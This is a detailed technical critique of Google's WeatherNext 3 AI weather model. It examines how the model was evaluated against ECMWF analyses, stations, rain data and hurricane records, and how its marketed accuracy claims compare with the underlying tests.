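Google's developer page *Benefits and limitations* lists speed as an advantage and says a complete 15-day forecast takes "minutes on a single TPU". That is true of a single WeatherNext 2 ensemble member. A WeatherNext 3 member does not fit in the memory of a single TPUv5p. If it did, it would take about 25 minutes to run, and the full ensemble would take more than a day. The claim may have been written for WeatherNext 2. The same page recommends WeatherNext 2 for customers who want to choose their own ensemble size.

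### Which changes made the difference

*WeatherNext 3* reports no ablations, tests in which developers remove one part of a model and measure how much worse it gets. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement over WeatherNext 2 comes from the satellite images, the larger network, the older data or dropout. The paper calls for ablations to explain why the new model is no better than the old one at forecasting some variables six hours ahead.

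Alet and colleagues did run such tests for WeatherNext 2. They started with a single network of GenCast's size, which forecast in 12-hour steps and wasn't trained on longer forecasts. Its CRPS was already 2.7% lower than GenCast's on average. Training on longer forecasts increased the advantage to 4%. The full model used four networks instead of one, made each network larger, and forecast in six-hour steps. Its advantage was 6.5%. The tests don't separate the effects of those last three changes, but they show that the basic design accounted for a good part of the gain.

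Google could run some tests of WeatherNext 3 without training a new network. It could run the finished model with average values in place of the satellite images, as in the older training data. This would probably exaggerate the value of the images, because the network always had them in the later stages of training, but it would give a rough upper limit. Google could also turn off dropout, or make all 64 ensemble members with one network, and see how the spread changes.

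Testing the effect of network size or the older ERA5 data requires retraining. A full repeat would take nearly seven chip-years per network, but a comparison on the 1° grid would take far less compute and could show whether the data from 1959 to 1978 helps at all.

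## Tests against ECMWF's analysis

Google's broadest test of WeatherNext 3 covers the globe for all of 2024 and scores forecasts against ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 3 beats WeatherNext 2 on most variables, heights and lead times. However, both models also start from this analysis and learn to predict it, so some of these results are better evidence than others.

### How Google ran the test

Google compared versions of WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to the end of 2023. It started a WeatherNext 3 forecast at 00 and 12 UTC every day in 2024, then calculated each model's CRPS against HRES-fc0, the starting state of ECMWF's HRES forecast. For example, the two-day score for a forecast that starts at 00 UTC on Monday compares it with the HRES starting state for 00 UTC on Wednesday.

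The test includes 732 starting times, but they fall at only two of the 24 times of day when WeatherNext 3 now starts a forecast. It leaves out the hourly runs, which start from a short HRES forecast instead of a fresh analysis. Those runs may be slightly less accurate for the same lead time.

Lead time counts from a run's official start, so WeatherNext 3 has newer data at the same lead time. Its 00 UTC run includes satellite images up to 05 UTC, while the newest observations in ECMWF's analysis are from 03 UTC. The comparison is fair from a user's point of view, because both models' forecasts come out about seven hours after the official start. But the scores combine the effects of a better network and newer data.

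### Upper-air results

In the medium range, WeatherNext 3's error for upper-air variables is roughly 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's. The largest gains are in humidity at middle and upper levels, where the satellites' two water vapour channels detect moisture.

*WeatherNext 3* equates the 5% with about six hours of extra lead time, so a forecast for five and a quarter days ahead would be as good as the old model's five-day forecast. The conversion depends on how fast errors grow. If the error grows by a fraction $g$ per day, reducing it by a fraction $p$ gains

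$$h = 24 \times \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ hours.}$$

The growth rates of another AI model's errors give a rough check. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of several AI models in 2025, including AIFS, an ECMWF model that makes single forecasts. The table shows the formula applied to AIFS's typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Variable and period | Error growth per day | Gain from a 5% lower error |
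|---|---|---|
| Temperature at about 1.5 km, days 5 to 7 | 20% | 7 hours |
| Temperature at about 1.5 km, days 7 to 10 | 12% | 11 hours |
| Geopotential at about 5.5 km, days 5 to 7 | 30% | 5 hours |
| Geopotential at about 5.5 km, days 7 to 10 | 15% | 9 hours |

Six hours is therefore a plausible average, although the CRPS of an ensemble does not necessarily grow at the same rate as the error of a single forecast. The same percentage improvement corresponds to more hours late in the forecast, when errors grow more slowly.

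The newest satellite image is two hours newer than the newest observation in the analysis, so fresher data alone could account for two of the six hours gained.

### Six hours and the historical pace

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. At that pace, a gain of six hours takes two and a half years.

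The WeatherNext 2 paper appeared in June 2025, 15 months before WeatherNext 3, so the new pace of improvement is about twice the old one. It is about three times the old one if counted from WeatherNext 2's product launch in November 2025. *WeatherNext 3* presents the gain as a sign of the "continued accelerated pace of progress" that AI models have made possible.

One pair of models can't establish a trend, especially when the result depends so much on which release date you choose. The two figures also measure different things. Bauer and colleagues used several decades of forecasts to measure how closely the predicted height of one pressure level, about 5.5 km up, matched the analysis outside the tropics. Google's figure averages the CRPS of many variables over a single year.

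The historical figure also includes gains from better observations and analyses, since each year's forecasts started from that year's analysis. Both WeatherNext models start from the same ECMWF analyses, so their comparison excludes those gains, apart from any due to the satellite images. However, WeatherNext 3 needs about 25 times as much chip time per forecast as WeatherNext 2, and Google may not be willing to repeat that increase every year or two.

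If 5% is worth six hours, the 6.5% improvement that Alet and colleagues found from GenCast to WeatherNext 2 is worth about eight. This suggests that AI models have been improving quickly, but it does not show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because the averages for the two upgrades cover different test years, variables and lead times.

The papers' figures are the better basis for comparing the gains from WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3. Google's developer page on evaluation gives "around 10-20%" for WeatherNext 2, well above the average in the WeatherNext 2 paper. Comparing that range with the 5% for WeatherNext 3 would suggest a sharp slowdown that the papers do not support.

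### Surface variables and the finer grid

WeatherNext 3 also has a lower error than WeatherNext 2 for every surface variable that both models predict, with the largest improvement in 2 m temperature. The WeatherNext 3 forecasts come from the 0.1° output trained on ECMWF data, not from the station head. Google scored both models on the 0.1° grid, so it interpolated WeatherNext 2's forecasts from 0.25°.

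Interpolation adds errors. Suppose WeatherNext 2 correctly predicts 2 °C at one grid point and 4 °C at the next, 0.25° to the east. Interpolation gives 2.8 °C for a point 0.1° east of the first. If that point lies in a valley where the analysis has 6 °C, WeatherNext 2 has an error of 3.2 °C there, even though it was right at both grid points.

Testing only at the points that both grids share avoids this. These points make up just 4% of the 0.1° grid, but WeatherNext 3's scores hardly change when the test is limited to them, so they seem to be a representative sample. WeatherNext 3 still scores better than WeatherNext 2 at these points, but by a smaller margin.

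The remaining advantage reflects better forecasts at points where both models predict directly. The finer grid may still have contributed, because WeatherNext 3 also receives surface data at 0.1° and can use the extra detail to improve its forecasts at those points. To measure that contribution, Google would have to train a version of WeatherNext 3 without the 0.1° grid.

Someone who needs a value every 10 km has to interpolate WeatherNext 2's output, so the full 0.1° test measures what they would gain by switching to WeatherNext 3. Comparing the models only at the points they share is a better test of whether the network's forecasting has improved.

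### New variables and ENS

Google compared WeatherNext 3 with ECMWF's ENS on the new variables (dewpoint, cloud cover and sunlight), and WeatherNext 3 had a substantially lower CRPS for all of them. For variables that WeatherNext 2 also predicts, WeatherNext 3 beats ENS by more than it beats WeatherNext 2.

Google downloaded some of the ENS forecasts from an archive that stores them at reduced resolution, which raised ENS's error at lead times divisible by six hours. For 2 m temperature, the most affected variable, Google estimates that this added about 0.02 °C to ENS's CRPS, much less than the gap between ENS and WeatherNext 3. Among the new variables, only dewpoint is affected.

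The sunlight test has a more basic problem. As with rain, the HRES starting state contains no total to use as a reference. In training, Google instead used the six-hour total from the previous HRES forecast, and it presumably did the same in the test. If so, the sunlight scores measure how well WeatherNext 3 predicts the output of ECMWF's physics-based model, including any errors in that model's clouds. ENS probably benefits from this too, because it runs the same physics-based model, so its worse score is stronger evidence in WeatherNext 3's favor.

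### Where WeatherNext 3 does not win

The main exceptions are some variables for which WeatherNext 3 is no better than WeatherNext 2 at six hours ahead, and occasionally at 12. This is surprising, because the newest satellite image in each run is from only an hour before the time the six-hour forecast describes.

*WeatherNext 3* does not identify the cause. The change in training data may be responsible. WeatherNext 2's main network learned to predict ECMWF states only for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, the same hours as in the test. WeatherNext 3's training examples can begin at any hour. In the data from 2016 onwards, the target six hours later is a real analysis for only one starting hour in six, and a short HRES forecast for the other five. The difference between an analysis and a short forecast can be large enough to matter when forecast errors are still small. But the network receives the time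 of day as an input, so it could have learned to allow for this difference.

Google says the six-hour scores have little practical effect because, by the time a forecast reaches users, those six hours have already passed. That is a good answer for people who use the forecasts. The poor first step also does little lasting damage, since WeatherNext 3 builds every later step on it and still soon overtakes WeatherNext 2.

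The reply does not cover the 12-hour cases. A run that starts at 00 UTC arrives at about 07 UTC, five hours before 12 UTC, so its 12-hour forecast is still quite useful. For surface variables, the hourly runs may make up for the weakness. At 10:30 UTC, a WeatherNext 3 user can take the 12 UTC forecast from the 03 UTC run, while a WeatherNext 2 user still depends on the 00 UTC run. The hourly runs contain no upper-air variables, so they don't help an airline planning around 12 UTC winds at cruising height.

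### What the analysis can measure

An analysis lets researchers test forecasts over the whole globe, even where direct measurements are scarce, and it is fairly accurate for large-scale weather. Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, a public comparison of forecasting models, describes upper-level variables such as temperature at 1.5 km as "well estimated". Tests against an analysis therefore support the 5% gain in the upper air better than the other results.

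The comparison with ENS is less fair. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains that such tests favour AI models because the models are trained on the same kind of data they are tested against, and often with the same error measure. Both are true of WeatherNext 3, which Google trained to predict HRES data with a low CRPS. ECMWF did not design ENS to minimise any particular score.

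The first advantage can be large in mountains. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's physics-based forecast. In mountainous regions, the AI models trained on HRES-fc0 were clearly better when scored against that dataset. They lost most of that lead when scored against ERA5, so much of their apparent skill there came from matching HRES-fc0.

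ENS may also score worse because it allows for errors in the analysis. Its members start from slightly different states, while every WeatherNext member starts from the same HRES data. Suppose the analysis gives 10 °C at a location where the true temperature is 11 °C, and the next analysis has the same error. Two ENS-like members at 9 and 11 °C score 0.5 against the analysis, while two members that both predict 10 °C get a perfect 0. Against the true temperature, the first pair still scores 0.5, but the second scores 1, which is worse. This matters most in the first day or so, before other forecast errors grow larger than those in the analysis.

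In Google's hourly scores for the first two days, forecasts can look more accurate than they are because they share a starting point with the reference. Between the main analysis hours, Google used short HRES forecasts as the reference. For a run that starts at 00 UTC, the reference for 05 UTC is a five-hour forecast from the same analysis. If that analysis has a storm in the wrong place, the forecast and the reference will probably both repeat the error. The measured error jumps at 06 UTC, when the reference switches to a new analysis with newer observations, and again every six hours.

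These problems largely cancel out when Google compares its two models in the upper air, because both learned from HRES data, start their forecasts from it and use CRPS in training. At the surface, WeatherNext 3 has an advantage because only it trained on the 0.1° data used as the reference.

*HealDA* (2026) recommends scoring forecasts against one fixed reference that does not come from an AI model, such as ECMWF's operational analysis, and Google's test does this. The paper describes an AI system that makes its own analyses from observations. When the system's developers scored three ensembles against these somewhat blurred analyses instead of ERA5, all three seemed to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time, far more than the six hours between the WeatherNext models.

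Comparing a forecast with HRES-fc0 can't reveal an error that both share. If the analysis is always 2 °C too warm in one valley, a model that reproduces the mistake scores better than one that predicts the real temperature. Such errors are most likely near the ground. Li and colleagues compared ERA5 with more than 10,000 weather stations and found typical differences of 2.1 °C in 2 m temperature and 2 m/s in wind speed, with larger temperature differences in rugged terrain. Part of the difference comes from ERA5's grid, which is coarser than that of HRES.

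The choice of ECMWF dataset also matters. ECMWF normally scores its forecasts against a different version of the analysis from the one used in these tests, with an extra processing step. That step mainly changes surface temperature, the surface variable in which WeatherNext 3 improves most.

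## Tests against stations, radar, rain gauges and storm records

Google also scored its 2024 forecasts against weather stations, three sets of rain data and the official records of tropical cyclones, because direct measurements can reveal errors that a forecast shares with ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 3 had lower errors than WeatherNext 2 in all of these tests, by margins ranging from a few percent to 60%. Much of that variation comes from the reference data rather than the forecasts.

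### Temperature, humidity and wind at airports

The main station test uses roughly 250 airports that Google kept out of training. *WeatherNext 3* reports that, at short lead times, the station head's CRPS for 2 m temperature is up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. The gain over ENS is similar for relative humidity, which Google calculated from temperature and dewpoint. The humidity test leaves out WeatherNext 2 because that model does not predict dewpoint.

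Two of Google's choices helped the older models. Google corrected the 0.25° and 0.1° temperature forecasts for the difference between the model's ground height and the station's, which improved the coarsest forecasts most. It left the station head's forecasts uncorrected because the adjustment made almost no difference to them. The 30% gain therefore doesn't come only from knowing each station's elevation. Google also interpolated between grid points because using the nearest point gave worse scores, especially on coarse grids.

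WeatherNext 3's 0.1° temperature forecast, which the network learned from ECMWF data, also does well at these airports, though not as well as the station head. Oddly, its error is large in the first hours and then drops sharply, probably because all 64 members start from the same ECMWF data. If those data give 12 °C at an airport where the thermometer reads 14 °C, every member is 2 °C too cold and the CRPS is 2. A few hours later, half the members might predict 11 °C and half 13 °C. Their average is still 2 °C too cold, but the CRPS falls to 1.5 because the spread between members now reflects some of the forecast's uncertainty.

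Google trained the station head on thermometer readings, so its ensemble members can differ by a realistic amount from the start of the forecast. Part of its advantage at short lead times probably comes from this spread rather than from a better central estimate. A simple statistical correction can also widen an ensemble's spread, but Google did not apply one to the other models.

There is some evidence that the station head does more than such a correction would. Using 2026 data, Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vernier*, compared WeatherNext 3 with a 3 km US model that they had corrected separately for each station and time of day. WeatherNext 3's average temperature error was 1.26 °C, against 1.43 °C for the corrected model. For wind, which the station head does not predict, WeatherNext 3's error was almost twice the corrected model's.

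In Google's own test, WeatherNext 3 lowers the CRPS for 10 m wind by 5% at early lead times. The forecast itself may have improved by more, because wind readings also depend on gusts and nearby buildings that no 10 km forecast can include. For example, if these local effects cause a typical error of 1.5 m/s and the forecast's own error is 1.0 m/s, the total error is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.80$ m/s, assuming the two are independent. Cutting the forecast's own error by 20%, to 0.8 m/s, lowers the total only to 1.70 m/s, or by about 6%.

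The station head is slightly overfitted to the stations it trained on. Its temperature CRPS is almost the same at training stations and held-out ones. But WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which Google did not train on station temperatures, have slightly higher errors at the training stations, so those stations are a little harder to forecast. Without overfitting, the station head should also have done slightly worse at the training stations. The effect is only a few percent, far too small to explain a 30% gain.

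### Places with few stations

Airport stations are better for a global test than the dense Mesonet networks, which are mostly in Europe and North America. But they also cluster in rich countries, and *WeatherNext 3* does not break down its station scores by region. The average gain could be large even if forecasts improved little in poorly observed regions. For example, if 80% of the test stations were in well-observed regions and had a 35% gain, while the other 20% had a 10% gain, the average would be 30%, assuming similar initial errors. It would still be 28% if the other stations had no gain.

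The gain in poorly observed regions could be larger or smaller than average. ECMWF's analysis is probably less accurate there, which leaves more room for improvement, but the station head had fewer readings from those regions to train on.

Shah and colleagues tested their own model more strictly. They divided their map of the US and its surroundings into 50 km squares and reserved every station in a tenth of the squares for the final test, so a test station was less likely to have a training station nearby. They also ran a test that withheld whole ecological regions. They warn that stations cluster in populated areas and at airports, and that a model can match all of them and still produce unrealistic weather between them.

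In its announcement, Google calls detailed local forecasts "particularly vital" for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. These regions may well need such forecasts most, but the station test is weakest in much of Africa and Latin America.

### Why the rain figure falls from 60% to 10%

Google compared the WeatherNext 3 rain forecast trained on PARDIG, Google's own rain estimate, with WeatherNext 2 and ENS. At early lead times, the PARDIG-trained forecast's CRPS was up to 60% lower when scored against IMERG, up to 30% lower against US radar and up to 10% lower against rain gauges.

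The radar data come from MRMS (Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor), a US product that merges about 180 ground radars and adjusts the result to match gauges. Google left out areas with poor radar quality. The gauge readings come from the weather-data company Synoptic.

The comparison with IMERG gives the largest figure, but IMERG is not independent of WeatherNext 3 because Google trained the network on it. The network could therefore learn how often IMERG shows rain, how smooth its storms are and which showers it tends to miss. The PARDIG-trained forecast shares most of that network, and both rain datasets draw on the same satellite. WeatherNext 2 and ENS were not trained this way. Their rain follows ECMWF's model, which shows light rain over a much larger part of the globe than IMERG does, and the test counts the difference as their error. The difference is often a real error, but IMERG is sometimes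 wrong too. NASA expects its satellite estimates to be less accurate over frozen surfaces, complex terrain and coasts.

WeatherNext 3 has one rain forecast trained on IMERG and another trained on PARDIG. The IMERG-trained forecast scores better when IMERG is the reference, but the PARDIG-trained one scores better against US radar, and the two do about equally well against daily gauge totals. At least part of the 60% therefore comes from matching IMERG rather than from predicting rain.

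The radar test is better evidence, because Google used no ground radar to train either PARDIG or WeatherNext 3. It also suggests that most of the gain over the United States comes from the new training data. The PARDIG-trained forecast's lead over the older models is about as large as the 30% lead that Shalev and colleagues found it had over the ECMWF-trained forecast from the same network. The ECMWF-trained forecast may therefore be hardly better than the older models' forecasts, despite the larger network and the live satellite images. Both figures are rounded and may refer to slightly different lead times.

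The gauge test is also independent, but two other things make its figure smaller. First, it uses 24-hour totals rather than the six-hour totals of the other two tests, so better timing counts for less. A shower that arrives three hours early usually still falls on the right day. Second, a gauge samples a spot a few centimetres across, while the forecast describes a 10 km square. As with wind, this adds an error that no global model can remove. The 10% therefore probably understates the improvement for a whole grid square, though it is a fair guide to what someone with a garden rain gauge would notice.

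The three tests also cover different places. IMERG includes the tropics and the oceans, while MRMS covers only the mainland United States. Most gauges are in the middle latitudes. Of the 36,678 Synoptic gauges that Shalev and colleagues used to test PARDIG, only 2,841 (8%) are between 30° north and 30° south, a belt that contains half the Earth's surface.

PARDIG's advantage over IMERG was larger in that belt. Its average critical success index (1 is perfect) was 0.36 both there and nearer the poles, while IMERG's was 0.24 there and 0.28 nearer the poles. Forecasts trained on PARDIG might therefore improve most in the tropics, but *WeatherNext 3* gives no regional rain scores to confirm this.

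### Rain probabilities

The CRPS scores the whole range of amounts that an ensemble predicts. To test the forecast probability of a particular event, such as at least 1 mm of rain in six hours, Google used the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

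Suppose it rains on three of ten days. Ana forecasts a 60% chance of rain every day and scores $(3 \times 0.4^2 + 7 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.30$. Ben forecasts 30% every day and scores 0.21. Cleo forecasts 60% on five days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. She scores 0.12.

A forecast is reliable if its probabilities match how often the event happens. Ben's and Cleo's forecasts are reliable, since it rained on 30% of Ben's 30% days and on 60% of Cleo's 60% days. Cleo's are more useful because they also separate likely wet days from dry ones, which improves their Brier score. Ana's are unreliable, because it rained on only 30% of her 60% days. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast probability, so a perfectly reliable forecast lies on the diagonal and Ana's lies below it.

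WeatherNext 3's probabilities of at least 1 mm of rain in six hours are more reliable than those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS throughout the 15-day forecast. *WeatherNext 3* describes the older models as overconfident, but their curves on the reliability diagram would also fall below the diagonal if they predicted rain too often, as ECMWF's model does compared with IMERG. Google used only IMERG as the reference for the diagram, so part of the improvement may again come from matching IMERG. ENS is especially unreliable six hours ahead, probably because a physics-based model needs some hours to develop realistic rain from its starting state.

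Google calculated Brier scores for forecasts of at least 0.2, 1 and 4 mm of rain in six hours. Both satellite-trained forecasts from WeatherNext 3 beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS at all three amounts, whichever rain data Google used as the reference. The gains are largest for small amounts, near the boundary between rain and no rain, where ECMWF's excess drizzle also harms forecasts most. They are therefore much more useful for predicting whether it will rain than for predicting floods.

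Four millimetres in six hours is moderate rain, an average of about 0.7 mm an hour. A test at that threshold counts 5 mm and 100 mm as the same event. Google stopped there because heavier rain is too rare for dependable scores. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always gives it a 0% chance gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.001. The CRPS presumably includes heavier rain, but it is too rare to affect the average much. The 2024 tests therefore do not show whether WeatherNext 3 predicts extreme rain any better than the older models.

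PARDIG gives some reason for optimism. During the July 2025 floods in Kerr County, Texas, its critical success index for rain of at least 15 mm an hour was 0.29, against 0.08 for IMERG, so WeatherNext 3 learned from data with more realistic downpours. But PARDIG estimates rain from satellite images of the storm itself, while a forecast model has to predict the storm before it forms.

### Where the 50% claim comes from

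Google's announcement makes two claims about rain. It repeats the 60%, 30% and 10% figures for early lead times, without naming the models in the comparison. It also says that people who use Search, Gemini or Maps to plan a day or more ahead will see "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts". It does not say what Google compared these forecasts with or how it measured accuracy.

The 50% figure probably comes from a developer page on which Google reports Brier scores and CRPS up to 50% lower than those of physics-based forecasts, with IMERG as the reference. If so, it does not measure the improvement over WeatherNext 2 or over what Search showed before, and it comes from the least independent of the three tests. The 60% and 50% figures can both be correct, since an advantage of 60% in the first hours could shrink to 50% after a day.

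| Claim | Measure | Compared with | Reference | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | CRPS, six-hour totals | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | IMERG | Early |
| Up to 30% | CRPS, six-hour totals | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | US radar | Early |
| Up to 10% | CRPS, 24-hour totals | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | Rain gauges | Early |
| Up to 50%, developer page | CRPS and Brier score | Physics-based forecasts | IMERG | Not stated |
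| Up to 50%, announcement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A day or more |

Press reports left out some of these details. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) kept the "up to" and the lead time but omitted the baseline. Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* omitted both the baseline and the lead time. The headline of 9to5Google's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 AI model in Search, Gemini* gave the figure as "50% more accurate precipitation forecasts", which presents the best case as the general one. Gear Live (2026) kept the two claims separate and noted that Google had made the measurements itself.

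These figures don't mean that the forecast is right 50% more often. In the ten-day example, Cleo's Brier score is 43% lower than Ben's, although both gave perfectly reliable probabilities. The largest improvement Google reports for the amount of rain in a gauge is 10%.

### The 2025 hurricane season

WeatherNext 3 also predicts the position, strength and size of tropical cyclones, which its predecessor already forecast well. The WeatherNext 2 now in service is almost the same model as WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google ran during the 2025 season. The only notable difference is that WeatherNext 2 also uses wind at 100 m, and *WeatherNext 3* describes the two models' performance as extremely similar. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the cyclone model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

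The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scored the model independently. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average track errors for the season. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual centre of a storm. The table converts the averages to kilometres.

| Lead time | Atlantic: Google | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: ECMWF | Eastern Pacific: Google | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: ECMWF |
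|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49 | 58 | 70 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
| 2 days | 77 | 91 | 121 | 72 | 76 | 100 |
| 3 days | 123 | 151 | 190 | 84 | 97 | 131 |
| 4 days | 207 | 211 | 234 | 105 | 144 | 185 |
| 5 days | 321 | 312 | 323 | 162 | 207 | 252 |

Google's ensemble average beat NHC's official Atlantic forecast up to four days ahead, though only narrowly at four. In the eastern Pacific, it was clearly better from two days onwards. Slides from NOAA, NHC's parent agency, call Google's model the "top performer" for the track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025.

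Its record for intensity, a storm's maximum sustained wind, is more mixed. In the Atlantic, Google's average error two days ahead was 12.3 knots (23 km/h), against 13.1 knots for NHC and 24.3 knots for ECMWF's model. Google and NHC were level at three days, and NHC was better at five. In the eastern Pacific, NHC had lower intensity errors at every lead time, and specialised US hurricane models also beat Google's from 60 hours onwards.

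The season was a small sample, with only 59 Atlantic forecasts in the five-day comparison. The scores also leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because Google's model was not yet available. NHC is also not a fully independent competitor, because it began to use AI models as guidance during the season as its forecasters gained experience with them, according to the National Weather Service.

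Still, the track results are unlikely to be due to chance. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google's model led again in 2026, up to 6 September. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that operational AI ensembles had a larger CRPS advantage over ENS near cyclones than globally.

### What WeatherNext 3 adds for cyclones

Google compared WeatherNext 3 with WeatherNext 2 on tropical and subtropical storms around the world in 2024, using the international storm archive IBTrACS as the reference. Both models' forecasts arrive about six hours late, so Google took each forecast from the previous run and adjusted it to the storm's latest observed state. A forecast at 12 UTC used the 06 UTC run. If that run had the storm 30 km too far west by 12 UTC, the adjustment would move the predicted track east. NHC treats late models similarly.

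The test includes a storm at a given time only if the storm existed then and both models predicted it. This makes the models' errors comparable, but it leaves out storms that either model missed and storms that a model predicted but that did not occur.

WeatherNext 3's average errors in cyclone track and intensity are slightly but consistently lower than WeatherNext 2's. The gain is larger for storm size at lead times of one to three days. Google measured size as the distance that winds of 34 knots (63 km/h) extend from the centre, which helps to determine which stretch of coast needs a warning. All these gains are much smaller than the extra day of accuracy that Google reported for the earlier cyclone model. One reason may be that the cyclone outputs still use the 0.25° grid.

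These results describe the ensemble average. For probabilities, the differences between members matter too, and here WeatherNext 3 is often worse than its predecessor. The usual check is the spread–skill ratio, which Shah and colleagues define as

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}{\text{RMSE}}.$$

The spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ ensemble members, and RMSE is the root-mean-square error of their average. With 64 members, the square root is almost exactly 1. A ratio near 1 means that the members differ by about as much as the forecast tends to be wrong. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is too narrow, or under-spread.

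Suppose the ensemble members predict an average maximum wind of 100 knots with a spread of 10 knots, but such forecasts are typically wrong by 15 knots. The ratio of spread to error is 0.67. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble gives about a 7% chance of winds above 115 knots, while the true chance is about 16%. An emergency planner who relied on the ensemble would underestimate that risk by more than half.

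WeatherNext 3 is generally under-spread, and more so than WeatherNext 2, for intensity and for how far 34-knot and 50-knot winds extend. For hurricane-strength winds of 64 knots, it is slightly more under-spread than WeatherNext 2 early in the forecast and slightly less so later. Its spread-to-error ratio for position is also slightly worse than WeatherNext 2's at first and slightly better later.

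Google suggests the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data, which would leave too little spread in its forecasts of new storms. Google added epistemic dropout to WeatherNext 3 to preserve spread, but this has evidently not fully solved the problem for cyclones. *WeatherNext 3* reports no cyclone CRPS, a score that combines accuracy and spread, so it is unclear whether the new model's storm probabilities are better overall. Forecasters could widen the ensemble with a statistical correction based on past storms while keeping the more accurate average.

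## Live tests and independent scores

In a live test, a model forecasts weather that hasn't happened yet, using only the data available at the time. Google ran a six-week test of roughly this kind in summer 2026. The start-up Brightband ranks weather models every day, and a former US hurricane forecaster has scored Google's storm forecasts for much of the 2026 season.

### What a live test adds

Even with 2024 left out of the training data, developers who try many designs and keep the one that does best on that test year end up with a model that suits it. Google guarded against this by using a version trained only on data up to the end of 2022 while it was developing the model. A live test eliminates the problem, because the test data do not exist yet when the developers make their choices.

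A live test can also cover the version that customers receive, which was trained on data up to 30 June 2026 and so is not the one Google scored on 2024. Its inputs are also less dependable, since live satellite images can arrive late. Google tells customers to expect forecasts within about 15 minutes of the scheduled time, but says delays in the incoming data occasionally put them an hour or more off schedule.

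Google's live test counts lead time from the official start, so releasing a forecast an hour late does not lower its score. The test uses only the 00 and 12 UTC runs, as did the 2024 test against ECMWF's analysis.

*WeatherNext 3* describes the test as "quasi-real time". The earliest forecasts were probably not live, because a model trained on data up to 30 June is very unlikely to have been ready by the morning of 1 July. Google presumably made them a little later from stored inputs. This gives the model no unfair advantage if those inputs are the ones it would have had on the day.

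### Six weeks against ECMWF's AI ensemble

The test covers 84 starting times from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The main rival is AIFS ENS v2, the second version of ECMWF's AI ensemble, which went into service on 12 May. AIFS ENS uses a training method related to Google's. It has a grid of about 30 km and 51 members, 50 of which start from slightly altered states.

| Forecast | Reference | WeatherNext 3 compared with AIFS ENS |
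|---|---|---|
| Upper air | Each model's own version of ECMWF's starting state | Better on every variable, by roughly 10% on average in the first week |
| Surface maps | HRES-fc0 at 0.1° | Much better, partly because of the choice of reference |
| Temperature and humidity | Airport stations kept out of training | Much better with the station head |
| Wind at 10 m | The same stations | About 5% better |
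| Rain | US radar | Better with the PARDIG-trained forecast, but noisy |
| Rain | Rain gauges | Much better with either satellite-trained forecast, but noisy |

At the error growth rates used earlier to convert percentages into hours, a 10% lower error on days five to seven equals about 10 to 14 hours of extra lead time. A model with 10% lower error than AIFS ENS would therefore be about as accurate six and a half days ahead as AIFS ENS is six days ahead. The same percentage equals fewer hours early in the forecast, when errors grow faster.

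AIFS ENS did about as well as WeatherNext 2 on station temperature and slightly worse on wind, but it was better than both WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ENS on rain. WeatherNext 3 therefore beat a stronger competitor at the rain gauges than those in the 2024 rain tests.

NASA's final IMERG data did not yet cover 2026, so Google could not use them as a reference. The 2026 results therefore lack the comparison that gave WeatherNext 3 its largest advantage in 2024, which was also the least independent one. In the remaining comparisons, as in 2024, the PARDIG-trained forecast scored better than the IMERG-trained one against radar but not against gauges.

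### Different yardsticks for the two models

Google scored WeatherNext 3's upper-air forecasts against HRES-fc0, and those of AIFS ENS against the starting state of its one unperturbed member. Both references come from the same ECMWF data. Google converts the data directly to a 0.25° grid, while ECMWF first converts them to AIFS's coarser grid and then to 0.25°.

The extra step can change the values noticeably. For example, if the original data give 6 °C in a narrow valley and 2 °C on the slopes around it, a direct conversion might keep 5 °C at a grid point in the valley, while a conversion through a coarser grid might leave 3 °C. If AIFS ENS started from the 3 °C value and Google scored it against the 5 °C value, it would have a 2 °C error at the start of the forecast.

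Giving each model its own reference avoids that penalty, but the two models are then scored on slightly different tasks. The AIFS reference is probably smoother, and a smooth field is easier to predict because it has less fine detail. If so, using separate references helps AIFS ENS, and the 10% figure slightly understates the lead over it.

Other differences also help WeatherNext 3. It has newer satellite images, and most AIFS ENS members start from altered states, which raises the error of AIFS ENS, like that of ENS, when forecasts are scored against an analysis. But the altered states should matter mainly in the first day or so, so they cannot easily explain a lead that lasts all week.

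WeatherNext 3's larger ensemble accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 10% difference, because the all-pairs CRPS adds about 2.0% to the score of a well-calibrated ensemble with 51 members and about 1.6% with 64.

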